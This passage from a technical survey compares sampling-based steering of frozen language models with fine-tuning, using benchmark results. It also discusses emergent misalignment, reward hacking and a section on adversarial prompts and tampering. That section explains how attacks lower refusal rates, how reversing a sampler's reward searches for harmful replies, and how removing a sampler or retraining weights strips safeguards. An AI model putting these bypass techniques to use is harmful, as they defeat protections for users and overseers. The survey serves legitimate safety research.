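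All of these models are small, and the Qwen2.5 models date from 2024. A GRPO run on 7,500 problems is also small. Companies now train their reasoning models on far more problems and for much longer, and these experiments don't show whether sampling from a frozen model could match the results of that training. Azizi and colleagues note that if the base model gives correct solutions almost no probability, sharpening can't find them, while reinforcement learning can in principle make them more likely.

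### Adding a reward and looking ahead

A sampler can use an outside reward as well as the model's own probabilities. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues did this with 16 particles, using trained process reward models for mathematics and science, and unit tests for programming. The table compares plain SMC with these rewards, GRPO, and their full method, which adds trial continuations and repair moves to SMC.

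| Model | Test | Ordinary decoding | SMC with reward | With look-ahead and moves | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.4 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 39.9 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 36.2 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
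| | GPQA | 33.3 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 33.3 |
| | HumanEval | 41.5 | 62.8 | 78.1 | 52.4 |

The full method scored higher than GRPO in eight of the nine rows. In the other row, MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO was ahead by 0.3 points, or one or two problems, so the claim in the abstract that the method consistently outperforms GRPO is slightly too strong. The abstract also lists the method's score on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B as 78.4 rather than 79.0, but the method is well ahead with either score.

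Without look-ahead and moves, the sampler scored below GRPO on MATH500 and GPQA for both Qwen models. With Qwen2.5-7B, it did no better on MATH500 than Power-SMC, which scored 71.6 in the same comparison without a reward model. For Qwen2.5-7B, a process reward model apparently helped only when the sampler could also correct its mistakes.

The gains on GPQA are uncertain because the test is small. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, lowering the temperature alone gave 43.0%, slightly more than the full method.

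#### What information each method receives

The programming scores in the table need the most caution, because unit tests were used both to guide the sampler and to score its answers. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues describe no separate set of tests for the reward, so the sampler was probably guided by the same tests that determined its score, whereas GRPO's answers were generated without test feedback.

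The paper's best-of-N baseline had no such help either, since it ranked programs by their probability. A fairer baseline would draw 16 programs, run the tests on each and return one that passes. It would solve every problem for which at least one of the 16 is correct, which could be far more than the 60.9% that best-of-N scored with Qwen2.5-7B.

Using tests this way is sensible for a programmer who already has them. The right comparison is then plain SMC with the same tests, which the full method beat by 9 to 15 points. Neither score measures how well a frozen model writes code when no tests exist.

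In mathematics and science the sampler had no access to the final answers, so the comparison with GRPO is cleaner. But the sampler used a second trained network to score its work and could make 16 attempts at once, while the GRPO model had one attempt and no scorer. A developer with a good process reward model could also use it with the GRPO model, for instance by drawing 16 solutions and keeping the highest-scoring one. Until someone runs that comparison with equal computation, the table doesn't show that freezing the model is better, only that a frozen model with a good scorer can beat a lightly trained model without one.

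### SMC and best-of-N, problem by problem

Best-of-N is the simpler way to use a reward model, so SMC has to beat it to justify the added complexity. In 2025, Puri and colleagues reported that it does, on average, across mathematics benchmarks. SMC could still do worse than best-of-N on some problems, because resampling can fill the pool with copies of one wrong solution, while best-of-N keeps all its attempts separate.

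Golowich and colleagues compared SMC with best-of-N on each problem of MATH500 separately. They steered an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of about one billion parameters, scored its partial solutions with a seven-billion-parameter process reward model, and ran each method 100 times per problem with N = 32. Each method returned its highest-scoring solution. On the vast majority of problems, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N. The results on AIME 2024 and 2025 were similar.

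This is good evidence that steering raised the average without making results worse on a large group of problems. The choice of models is unusual, though, because the scorer was about seven times as large as the model it steered. Someone with enough memory for the scorer could instead use a larger model to write the solutions, and the experiment doesn't show which would work better.

#### When a less accurate reward model works better

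Golowich and colleagues also tested whether a process reward model leads to more correct answers when its scores are closer to the base model's true chance of finishing correctly. They selected ten problems from MATH500 and varied a temperature to make the reward model's scores more or less extreme. At each temperature, they estimated how far the resulting distribution over partial solutions was from the correct one, and measured the accuracy of a randomly chosen final particle.

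Settings that were further from the correct distribution often gave higher accuracy. The researchers suspect that extreme scores are better at removing wrong partial solutions but also remove some correct ones. Suppose half of the correct solutions to a problem use algebra and half use geometry. A scorer that rejects every wrong solution and every geometric one lets through only correct answers, but it badly distorts the distribution because half of the target is missing.

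Losing the geometric solutions does no harm in a mathematics problem, so a user who wants a single right answer may not need SMC to stay close to its target, which is what the theorems address. The experiment shows that calibration and usefulness do not always improve together, but it covered only ten problems and changed the scale of one reward model's scores without comparing better and worse reward models.

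### Resampling by the model's own confidence

Reward models exist for mathematics but not for many other subjects. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* uses no reward model and instead scores particles by the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. After every 128 tokens, the filter favours particles whose recent entropy is low.

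The tests used a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters and the hardest quarter of the AIME problems from each of three years. Compared with sampling 16 independent solutions, sequential Monte Carlo with 16 particles raised the average accuracy of a single solution from 17.0% to 22.8% on the 2024 problems, from 4.9% to 8.3% on the 2025 problems, and from 5.6% to 14.7% on the 2026 problems.

On a set of 30 problems, the largest gain is less than one additional problem. Majority voting over the final solutions gave mixed results. On the 2026 problems, the vote was right 17.9% of the time with the filter and 3.6% without it, but on the 2025 problems it was right 10.7% of the time either way. The authors describe their weights as heuristic and do not claim that the output follows a particular target distribution.

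The same paper has a variant for problems on which the model consistently starts from a wrong assumption. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes a hint that leaves out the final answer. At the start of the solution, the method mixes the small model's ordinary predictions with those it makes when given the hint. Later resampling favours particles on which the two sets of predictions agree. On the full set of AIME 2026 problems, this raised single-answer accuracy from 50.1% to 62.5% with eight particles. The small model's weights stayed frozen, but part of the improvement must come from information from the larger model.

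### When likely answers are right

Power-SMC and the entropy filter both assume that a confident model is more often correct. The power distribution allows an exact statement of what this requires. Let c(x) be 1 if solution x is correct and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the average of c under the power distribution gives

d/dα (accuracy) = covariance of c(x) and log p0(x),

where the covariance is over solutions to the same problem, drawn from the power distribution. Raising α therefore improves accuracy only if correct solutions to that problem tend to be more probable than wrong ones.

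This condition can easily fail. Suppose again that the correct solution has a probability of 0.3, but that one wrong solution has 0.4 and three others have 0.1 each. With α = 4, the correct solution's share falls from the base model's 30% to 0.0081/0.034, or about 24%, and it approaches zero as α grows. More particles would not help, because even a perfect sampler would usually return the wrong solution that the target favors.

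*When are likely answers right?* (2026) measured the relationship between an answer's probability and its correctness, using eight decoding methods, including Power-SMC, on six benchmarks. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Within a benchmark, a model's more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. The relationship was strongest on MATH500, where power sampling has its best-known results. It was negative for base models on IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows instructions about its form.

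That relationship holds across answers to different problems. A user can use it to judge which problems the model has probably solved, since the model tends to answer easy problems both confidently and correctly. SMC compares particles that all answer the same problem, and the study found no consistent relationship for this comparison. Changing a method's settings, for example by giving Power-SMC more particles, almost always produced more probable texts, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

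The gains on MATH500 are compatible with this finding. Among answers to the same problem, probability predicted correctness better when the model already solved that problem fairly often. Sharpening can then turn a solution that appears in a third of attempts into one that appears nearly every time, as in the example with ten unlikely errors. On problems that the model usually gets wrong, its probabilities predict correctness poorly, so the sampler needs a score from another source, such as a test, a checker or a trained reward model.

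## Results on human preferences and harmful outputs

Helpfulness and harmlessness can't be checked exactly, so researchers score replies with reward models, other language models or people. There is little direct evidence about how SMC affects these qualities. The toxic-story experiment with twisted SMC tested how well the sampler could find toxic text, and most other SMC experiments used tasks with exact checks. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) includes human preferences among its possible rewards, but for diffusion models.

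Researchers have compared several methods related to SMC with preference-trained models. These methods use the same kind of reward as SMC, and some have the same target distribution, but they use a different sampler. Their results can show whether reward-guided sampling competes with preference training, but not how well SMC would perform.

### Sampling from the target of preference training

QAlign, the sampler that Faria and Smith propose, aims at the same target as KL-penalised training and applies Metropolis-Hastings moves to a single reply. In each step, the program picks a random position in the reply, has the frozen model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

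min(1, exp(β · (new reward − old reward)) · old length / new length).

The base model's probabilities cancel because the base model wrote both endings. The length ratio corrects for any given position being less likely to be picked in a longer text. With β = 2, the value used in the preference experiments, the program has a 37% chance of accepting a reply of equal length that scores half a point lower. It needs rewards only for complete replies and doesn't need the token probabilities.

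The program returns the reply that agrees most with the others in the chain, rather than the one with the highest reward. For questions with a definite answer, it takes the most common answer among all the replies. For open-ended tasks, it takes the reply that shares the most words with the others on average.

The main experiment used the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B with its weights frozen. The Tülu 3 developers had also released a version trained further with DPO on 271,000 preference pairs, and a reward model trained on the same data. The comparison is unusually fair because both sides start from the same weights and learn from the same preferences. Every method used 1,024 samples per question, including the DPO model, whose answer was chosen by majority vote.

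| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, best-of-N | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Frozen model, majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Frozen model, weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Frozen model, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO model, majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

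QAlign had a higher average than the DPO model but led on only two of the five tests, trailing by less than a point on the other three. Most of its lead in the average comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Without that test, the two averages differ by about 0.3 points, so the result is better described as a tie.

The weighted vote is the most informative result for SMC. It draws complete replies from the frozen model and weights each by exp(βr), which is importance sampling towards QAlign's target. The gap of almost eight points between it and QAlign suggests that moving towards better replies during sampling helps, compared with only weighting them at the end. SMC is also meant to provide that benefit, but the experiment didn't include it. Best-of-N did worst, because choosing the top-scoring reply favours the reward model's mistakes more as the number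 of replies grows, here to 1,024.

None of the five tests contains harmful requests. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and MMLU-Redux tests academic knowledge. TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring an alignment property, but here the model had to pick the true statement from a list, which differs from answering honestly without being given options.

QAlign also needs a lot of computation at this setting. Each step rewrites half of the reply on average, so 1,024 steps generate as many tokens as about 512 complete replies. A model with eight billion parameters needs roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations per token. If replies are 400 tokens long and scoring doubles the work, QAlign uses about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per question. DPO training took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations, so QAlign would exceed that total after about 2,700 questions.

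### Scoring helpfulness and harm separately

Chittepu and colleagues tested harmfulness directly. With their calibrated penalty, a reply scores r − λc, where a reward model r scores helpfulness and a cost model c scores harm. They choose λ to keep the average cost within a set limit.

Suppose a user asks a risky question and the model produces three candidates. A detailed and dangerous answer has reward 3 and cost 4, a careful answer has reward 2 and cost 1, and a refusal has reward −1 and cost −2. With λ = 0, the dangerous answer wins. With λ = 0.6, the scores are 0.6, 1.4 and 0.2, so the careful answer wins. With λ = 2, the refusal wins. In the experiment, calibration gave λ = 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B, and the researchers used 2.0 as the example of too strong a penalty.

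The experiment compared best-of-N with two ways of fine-tuning the same supervised model. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning with separate reward and cost models, and SafeDPO is a variant without reinforcement learning. Each method was tested on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human labels for helpfulness and harm.

Safe-RLHF best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness, whether specialised scoring models or GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. Best-of-N sampling from a frozen model, with the calibrated λ, matched SafeDPO, the weaker of the two safety-training methods. The specialised models rated best-of-N as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two about equally.

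The choice of judge affected the measured effect of λ as well as the ranking. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with λ, even when λ was zero and the specialised models rated the output as very harmful. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models, so both of its scores seem to reflect general quality. Chittepu and colleagues prefer the specialised judges for this reason. That is sensible for measuring the trade-off, but these judges may miss the same problems as the scorers that guided the sampling.

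Methods that steered the model token by token did poorly. The specialised judges rated them less harmful but also less helpful than the supervised model they started from. The strongest of them, CD-Q, trains a network to predict future reward from a partial reply, much as a twist function does. The weaker ones either score partial replies with a reward model meant for complete replies, or assume that every partial reply deserves the same label as the finished one. SMC would also depend on predicting future reward from partial replies, although its importance weights could correct some of the errors.

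### Searching block by block

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaSearch, a method that is closer to SMC. AdaSearch draws several candidates for the next block of a reply, keeps the one with the highest reward, and continues from there. It resembles a particle filter that always fills the pool with copies of the best particle. Since it has no importance weights, it searches for a high reward rather than sampling from a target distribution.

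AdaSearch draws most of its candidates early, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 across four blocks instead of 3 in each. On 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, the variance of the reward among candidates fell by almost 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth. The opening of a reply apparently determines much of its score, perhaps because a reply that starts with a refusal tends to keep refusing. This is encouraging for SMC because in mathematics, early scores were poor predictors and caused the particles to collapse.

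Most win rates in the study compare a model with its own ordinary replies, so they cannot be used to rank different models. One comparison uses a common opponent, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the smaller model's reply on HH-RLHF.

| Smaller model | Ordinary decoding | Best-of-N | AdaSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 42.0% | 42.7% | 71.1% |
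| After supervised fine-tuning | 64.6% | 57.1% | 84.3% |
| After DPO | 70.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% |

The supervised model with AdaSearch did considerably better than the DPO model without it. When both used AdaSearch, the DPO model scored only half a point higher. Supervised fine-tuning still mattered, because the base model with AdaSearch only matched the DPO model without it. These results support freezing a model after supervised fine-tuning and using search instead of preference training. Quamar and colleagues also trained two DPO models themselves, and their search did better than both.

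The best-of-N results are a reason for caution. When GPT-4.1 compared them directly, it preferred best-of-N to the supervised model's ordinary replies 69.3% of the time, but best-of-N won less often against the large Llama model than those ordinary replies did. Both results can be true if the judge's preferences are inconsistent, and with 300 prompts some of the difference may be chance. The large model was also a weak opponent, since the small DPO model beat it 71% of the time without any search. Win rates also don't measure how often either model gives a harmful reply.

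Other samplers have not yet been compared with a fine-tuned version of the model they steer. Li and colleagues report that a frozen 13-billion-parameter model earned an average reward of 4.06 on HH-RLHF with their sampler, compared with 3.49 for best-of-5 and 3.13 for ordinary decoding. They trained only the small draft model on preferences, so the result doesn't show how the large model would have scored after the same training. Madhow and colleagues compared their rejection method with best-of-N on tasks such as writing three sentences that start with A, B and C. Their method achieved similar results with 20–40% fewer queries, but the tasks have little to do with harm.

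### Changing the strength of preferences after training

Sampling can also adjust a model that has already had preference training. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, tested an earlier method called DeRa, which runs the supervised model and its DPO version side by side. It draws each token from a distribution proportional to

p_DPO(x_t | x_<t)^λ · p0(x_t | x_<t)^(1−λ),

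where p0 is the supervised model. With λ = 0 this is the supervised model, and with λ = 1 it is the DPO model. With λ = 2, a token whose probability DPO had raised from 0.1 to 0.2 gets 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4 before rescaling. In terms of the target distribution, λ multiplies β, so the developer can strengthen or weaken the preferences without retraining.

DeRa only approximates that target because it rescales after every token. Low-temperature sampling only approximates the power distribution for the same reason. Importance weights could correct DeRa's approximation. DeRa also runs two models for every token.

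Zhu and colleagues propose InRa, which avoids storing a second model by adding one trainable layer at the bottom of the supervised model and leaving the original layers frozen. The model processes the text both with and without the new layer, and the program mixes the two predictions using λ. The table gives win rates in percent on two tests in which a language model judges answers to chat prompts. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length.

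| Model | Test | Supervised | DPO | DeRa, λ = 2 | InRa, λ = 1 | InRa, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 3.1 | 20.2 | 28.6 | 20.5 | 20.9 |
| | Arena-Hard | 3.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 | 24.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 5.4 | 25.2 | 36.5 | 25.7 | 31.0 |
| | Arena-Hard | 8.3 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 50.3 |

The single added layer roughly matched full DPO at λ = 1 and beat it in every comparison at λ = 2. DeRa was less reliable with smaller models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 9.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 15.6% for DPO.

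On a benchmark of two-turn conversations, InRa's gains on the first reply did not always carry over to the second. As λ rose from 0.5 to 2, the first-turn score of Qwen2.5-7B with InRa increased from 8.17 to 8.51 out of 10, but its second-turn score fell from 7.53 to 5.58, a drop that tests of single replies would have missed. Full DPO scored 7.80 on the second turn. DeRa showed no such drop, and InRa on Llama 3.1 8B did not drop as much, so the problem may be specific to the Qwen adapter.

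Both methods still depend on preference training, but they let a developer choose its strength afterward. Their results show that the strength fixed during training may not be the best one.

### Training against the outputs that a sampler finds

Average scores are a poor measure of rare failures. If a model gives a terrible reply once in a million times, a training run with 80,000 sampled replies has about an 8% chance of containing one. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a reply only when the model has sampled it, so progress slows as failures become rarer.

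In RePULSe, their 2025 training method, Zhao and colleagues look for these failures with the second language model described earlier. It learns to sample from a target proportional to p(x)·exp(−βr(x)), where p is the main model in its current state. The minus sign makes low-reward texts more probable, while the factor p(x) keeps the search on texts that the main model might actually produce. Each update then moves the main model's weights in the direction

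(average of (r(x) − b) · ∇ log p(x) under p) − α · (average of ∇ log p(x) under the low-reward target).

The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning, with b as the average reward. The second part lowers the probability of the bad texts, and α sets its strength.

In a small test, the model DistilGPT2 continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of producing any word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level. The average reward was nearly the same for all methods.

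The larger tests used the models with 135 million and one billion parameters and a mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts. A reply counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger one. These thresholds mostly caught egregious replies. All methods could draw the same total number of samples, but RePULSe used half of its samples for the second model, so its main model received half as many updates.

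It still gave a better trade-off between average reward (including the KL penalty) and the probability of a bad reply. With the smaller model, the improvement appeared mainly where bad replies were already rare. The same reward model guided the training and identified the bad replies, so if it scored a harmful reply highly, the training would not have discouraged that reply and the evaluation would not have counted it as bad.

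Zhao and colleagues also tried an automated attack that searches for ten tokens to append to a prompt so that the model gives a chosen bad reply. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 1,000 sampled replies was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test covered only ten prompts.

RePULSe's advantage depends on how far ordinary training has progressed. When the KL penalty was weaker and the models were still improving, the ordinary methods made twice as many passes over the data as RePULSe and did much better. The second model may also have trouble learning at a larger scale, because a well-trained main model produces few bad replies for it to start from.

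RePULSe suggests using a sampler to search for rare failures during development, when nobody is waiting for a reply, and then using those failures to update the model's weights. A developer can also steer a model that has already had safety training, as Ji and colleagues did with Beaver-7B-v3.

### Adversarial prompts and tampering

A hostile prompt attacks a sampler by changing the base model's distribution. Suppose the frozen model opens with a refusal 5% of the time when someone asks for something dangerous, and every other opening leads to a harmful reply. If sixteen particles draw their openings from the base model, none contains a refusal in 44% of runs. If an attack lowers the refusal rate to 0.5%, this rises to 92%.

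If every particle scores badly, the program can return a fixed refusal, which doesn't depend on the model. The system's safety then depends on the scorer, and an attacker will try to find replies that are harmful but score well. A strict threshold also makes the system refuse more harmless requests. A fine-tuned model can use the same fallback and should need it less often.

Someone who has a copy of the weights can run the frozen model without the external sampler, because the sampler is a separate program. They would then be using the base model, which may have had no safety training at all. Fine-tuned safeguards can't be bypassed this way, but the person can remove them by training the model further on examples of compliance. This takes some data, computation and skill, though far less than building the model. Fine-tuning therefore sets a somewhat higher barrier, but neither method can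 stop a determined person with full access.

If the provider keeps the model on its own servers, users can't remove the sampler or retrain the weights. The remaining risks are theft and misuse by insiders. A thief who copied only the weights would get an aligned model if the provider had relied on fine-tuning, but an unaligned one if it had relied on sampling.

A sampler can also work against safeguards in the weights. Reversing the sign of the reward makes it search for harmful replies, and QAlign needs only the ability to continue a partial text. Madhow and colleagues warn that methods like theirs are dual use for this reason. RePULSe creates a similar hazard during development because it trains a second model to produce bad replies. Zhao and colleagues point out that a capable version of that model could do serious harm if someone leaked or stole it. Fine-tuning that makes harmful replies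 very rare only increases the amount of sampling an attacker needs.

### Longer conversations, agents and larger models

The preference experiments mostly used short, single replies. Li and colleagues limited replies to 128 tokens, and RePULSe's larger model generated at most 100. In a long conversation, a user can split a dangerous request into parts that each look harmless. Scoring one reply at a time would miss this, so the scorer would need the whole conversation as input.

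None of the preference comparisons involved agent actions such as editing files or sending messages. A reward model trained to compare chat replies may be poor at detecting whether an agent has exceeded its permissions or left something out of its report. The finding that the opening largely determines the score may also not apply to agents, since an agent can begin a task properly and go wrong many steps later.

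The frozen models were small as well, with at most 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models they were compared with were similarly small, and most had been trained on one or two public datasets. Companies train their current assistants much more extensively, so a tie with Tülu's DPO model is weak evidence that a frozen model could tie with one of those assistants. Larger models might also make sampling easier, because they produce good replies more often.

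The system card a company publishes with a model describes the finished model, so it cannot show how an earlier version would have behaved with a sampler in place of the last stages of training. The developer could test this by freezing the model before preference training, running SMC with the same reward model, and giving both versions the same harmful requests, harmless requests and multi-turn attacks. The fine-tuned version would need to use the same amount of computation per reply, for instance by drawing several replies and keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

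## Which kinds of drift a frozen model avoids

Freezing a model's weights prevents some kinds of drift completely and hardly affects others. Fine-tuning can cause drift in the weights, which can affect the reply to any prompt. A frozen model avoids this, but the system around it still includes a potential, a sampler and often a trained twist, all of which can produce unwanted changes.

### Side effects on other behaviour

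A model uses the same weights for everything it does. Training adjusts them to improve its performance on the training examples, and ordinary supervised training does nothing to protect abilities those examples don't use. The street-navigation model described at the beginning lost its ability to tell left from right this way.

Forgetting also occurs with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights in place. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used adapters with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model. Plain supervised training still badly damaged the model's general abilities, even with very small datasets and few training steps. Although an adapter has few parameters, its effect spreads over the model's full weight matrices.

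Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised training. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning consistently forgot less while learning new tasks about as well. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised training forgets more. Theory seems to predict the opposite, because supervised training minimises the direction of the KL divergence that penalises lost modes. That prediction held in a simplified model with a single mode, but reinforcement learning forgot less when the model had several modes, which is closer to a real language model.

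Reinforcement learning can still harm abilities outside the training task. According to *Reasoning with Sampling*, GRPO training on mathematics lowered Phi-3.5-mini's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, though it raised the scores of both Qwen models. The size of the fall is uncertain because Azizi and colleagues measured 51.8% for the same model before GRPO training.

SMC avoids this trade-off. A constraint that only one reply in a hundred satisfies moves the target far from the base model on that prompt, and fine-tuning toward that target could cause a lot of forgetting. With SMC, divergence from the base model stays at zero on every prompt the developer doesn't steer.

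#### Broad misalignment from narrow training

The side effects of fine-tuning can include harmful behaviour as well as lost skills. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested a contract killing to someone unhappy in a marriage. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

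The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for instance for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content. The effect did appear in a model that had received no alignment training, so it can't be only a loss of safety training.

The amount of misalignment that fine-tuning causes varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They divided each increase in bad behaviour by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.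 Qwen's average may be so low because the adapter reached only part of the model's unusual architecture. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, and its share of coherent replies fell by 23 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training reverses the misalignment. When Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for reply length, most of that rapid recovery disappeared.

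These experiments used deliberately bad data, so they provide limited evidence about alignment fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues also trained matching models on the same prompts with good replies, and those models showed almost no increase in misalignment, so changing weights is evidently not enough to cause the problem. The risk comes from undetected faults in the training data or the reward, because a narrow fault can have broad consequences. Researchers have also produced emergent misalignment in models that exploited flaws in their reward during training.

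#### What a faulty potential changes

Suppose a faulty scorer gives insecure code higher scores. A sampler that uses this scorer returns more insecure code, but if the sampler runs only on programming requests, the model's answers about marriage stay the same. Switching the sampler off restores the original behaviour exactly.

While the sampler runs, it can still change features of the replies that nobody meant to change. For example, 30% of a model's replies to a medical question might state a dose, and a checker for dangerous advice might reject 80% of those replies but only 5% of the others. The share of accepted replies that state a dose would then be 0.06/(0.06 + 0.665), or about 8%, even if most of the doses were correct and useful.

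Something like emergent misalignment could also occur within one reply. Suppose 1% of a model's programming replies read as if a malicious author wrote them, and 90% of these contain insecure code, compared with 5% of the rest. If the potential accepts only insecure code, the share of malicious replies rises to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. Such a reply may contain malicious comments as well as insecure code, and it can influence the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation starts from the original distribution.

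LoRA fine-tuning is also reversible, since removing the adapter restores the original model. The advantage of sampling is that a potential affects only the replies it scores, while an active adapter can affect the reply to any prompt. A developer could narrow this difference by switching the adapter on only for certain requests.

### Loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of a model's replies to a single prompt. The usual measure in mathematics is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k independent samples is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p, that problem contributes

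1 − (1 − p)^k.

One model might solve every problem 60% of the time, while another always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one sample per problem, the second model does better, solving 90% to the first model's 60%. With 16 samples per problem, the first solves practically every problem, while the second still solves 90%.

Azizi and colleagues found a similar pattern on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO was slightly ahead with one sample but levelled off near 90% after seven or eight samples, while Power-SMC continued to improve and reached about 98% with 16. The Metropolis-Hastings sampler had almost the same curve as Power-SMC, which suggests that the diversity comes from their shared target distribution and not from the algorithm.

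The result is good evidence that this GRPO run made some solutions very rare, but not that SMC finds more solutions for the same computation. Each Power-SMC sample came from a separate run with 64 particles, so 16 samples required generating 1,024 texts, compared with 16 for GRPO. *Reasoning with Sampling* also found that ordinary decoding from the base model caught up with power sampling at high k. A user who can check answers and try many times could therefore get similar coverage from ordinary decoding with far less computation. Power sampling mainly helps a user who wants a good first answer without losing the other solutions.

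The 16 samples have to come from separate runs because resampling copies particles within a run, and after several rounds most of them may share the same opening. Suppose a problem can be solved with algebra but not geometry, and each run is equally likely to end up with either. All the particles in a single run then fail half the time, however many there are, while 16 separate runs all end up with geometry only once in 65,536 cases. An application that shows a user several alternatives should run the sampler several times, or at least select particles that diverged early.

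Sampling also can't preserve diversity that the target lacks, and raising β or α makes the target less diverse. At α = 4 the loss can be moderate. In the earlier example where sharpening lowered the probability of the correct solution from 30% to 24%, 16 independent samples would still include that solution about 99% of the time. A developer can also lower α for the next request, whereas a model narrowed by training usually needs more training to recover its diversity.

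Coverage on mathematics problems is a limited measure of diversity. Two solutions with the same final answer count as the same success even if they use different methods, and a lucky guess also counts as a success. The MATH500 result is also weak evidence about the range of styles or opinions in ordinary conversation.

### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Freezing the weights gives much less protection against a faulty reward. A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and it always makes some mistakes. Selecting weakly for a high score mostly picks better replies, but stronger selection increasingly picks replies that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

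In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking in methods that don't change the weights. Under their assumptions, which include converting rewards to percentiles, they prove that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the abstract they call the rise and fall inevitable, which is too strong because the theorem also allows quality to keep rising.

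The theorem covers best-of-N and also distributions of the form p0(x)·exp(βr(x))/Z, the usual target of SMC. For these targets the slope has the same form as for the power distribution:

d/dβ (average true quality) = covariance of true quality and r.

A larger β helps as long as higher-scoring replies in the current target tend to be better. It starts to hurt when the highest-scoring replies are mostly ones the reward model overrates.

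Suppose a base model gives an ordinary reply 70% of the time, a good one 29%, and flattering nonsense 1%. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so it wrongly ranks the nonsense highest. The table shows how often each method returns a good reply.

| β of the exact target | Good replies | N in best-of-N | Good replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 1 | 29% |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 88% |
| 2 | 63% | 30 | 74% |
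| 3 | 55% | 100 | 37% |
| 5 | 16% | 300 | 5% |

Each additional sample in best-of-N makes the selection stronger, whereas in SMC β sets the strength and additional particles only bring the output closer to the target for that β. A developer who has found a good β can therefore add particles without making the output drift towards ever higher scores.

If β is too high, however, better sampling makes the replies worse. With β = 5, drawing ten complete replies and weighting them at the end returns a good one about 86% of the time, because the nonsense usually doesn't appear among the ten. Adding particles lowers this figure towards the target's 16%. A good twist would do the same with fewer particles by guiding the sampler to the nonsense. A quality test with few particles can therefore make a bad target look safe.

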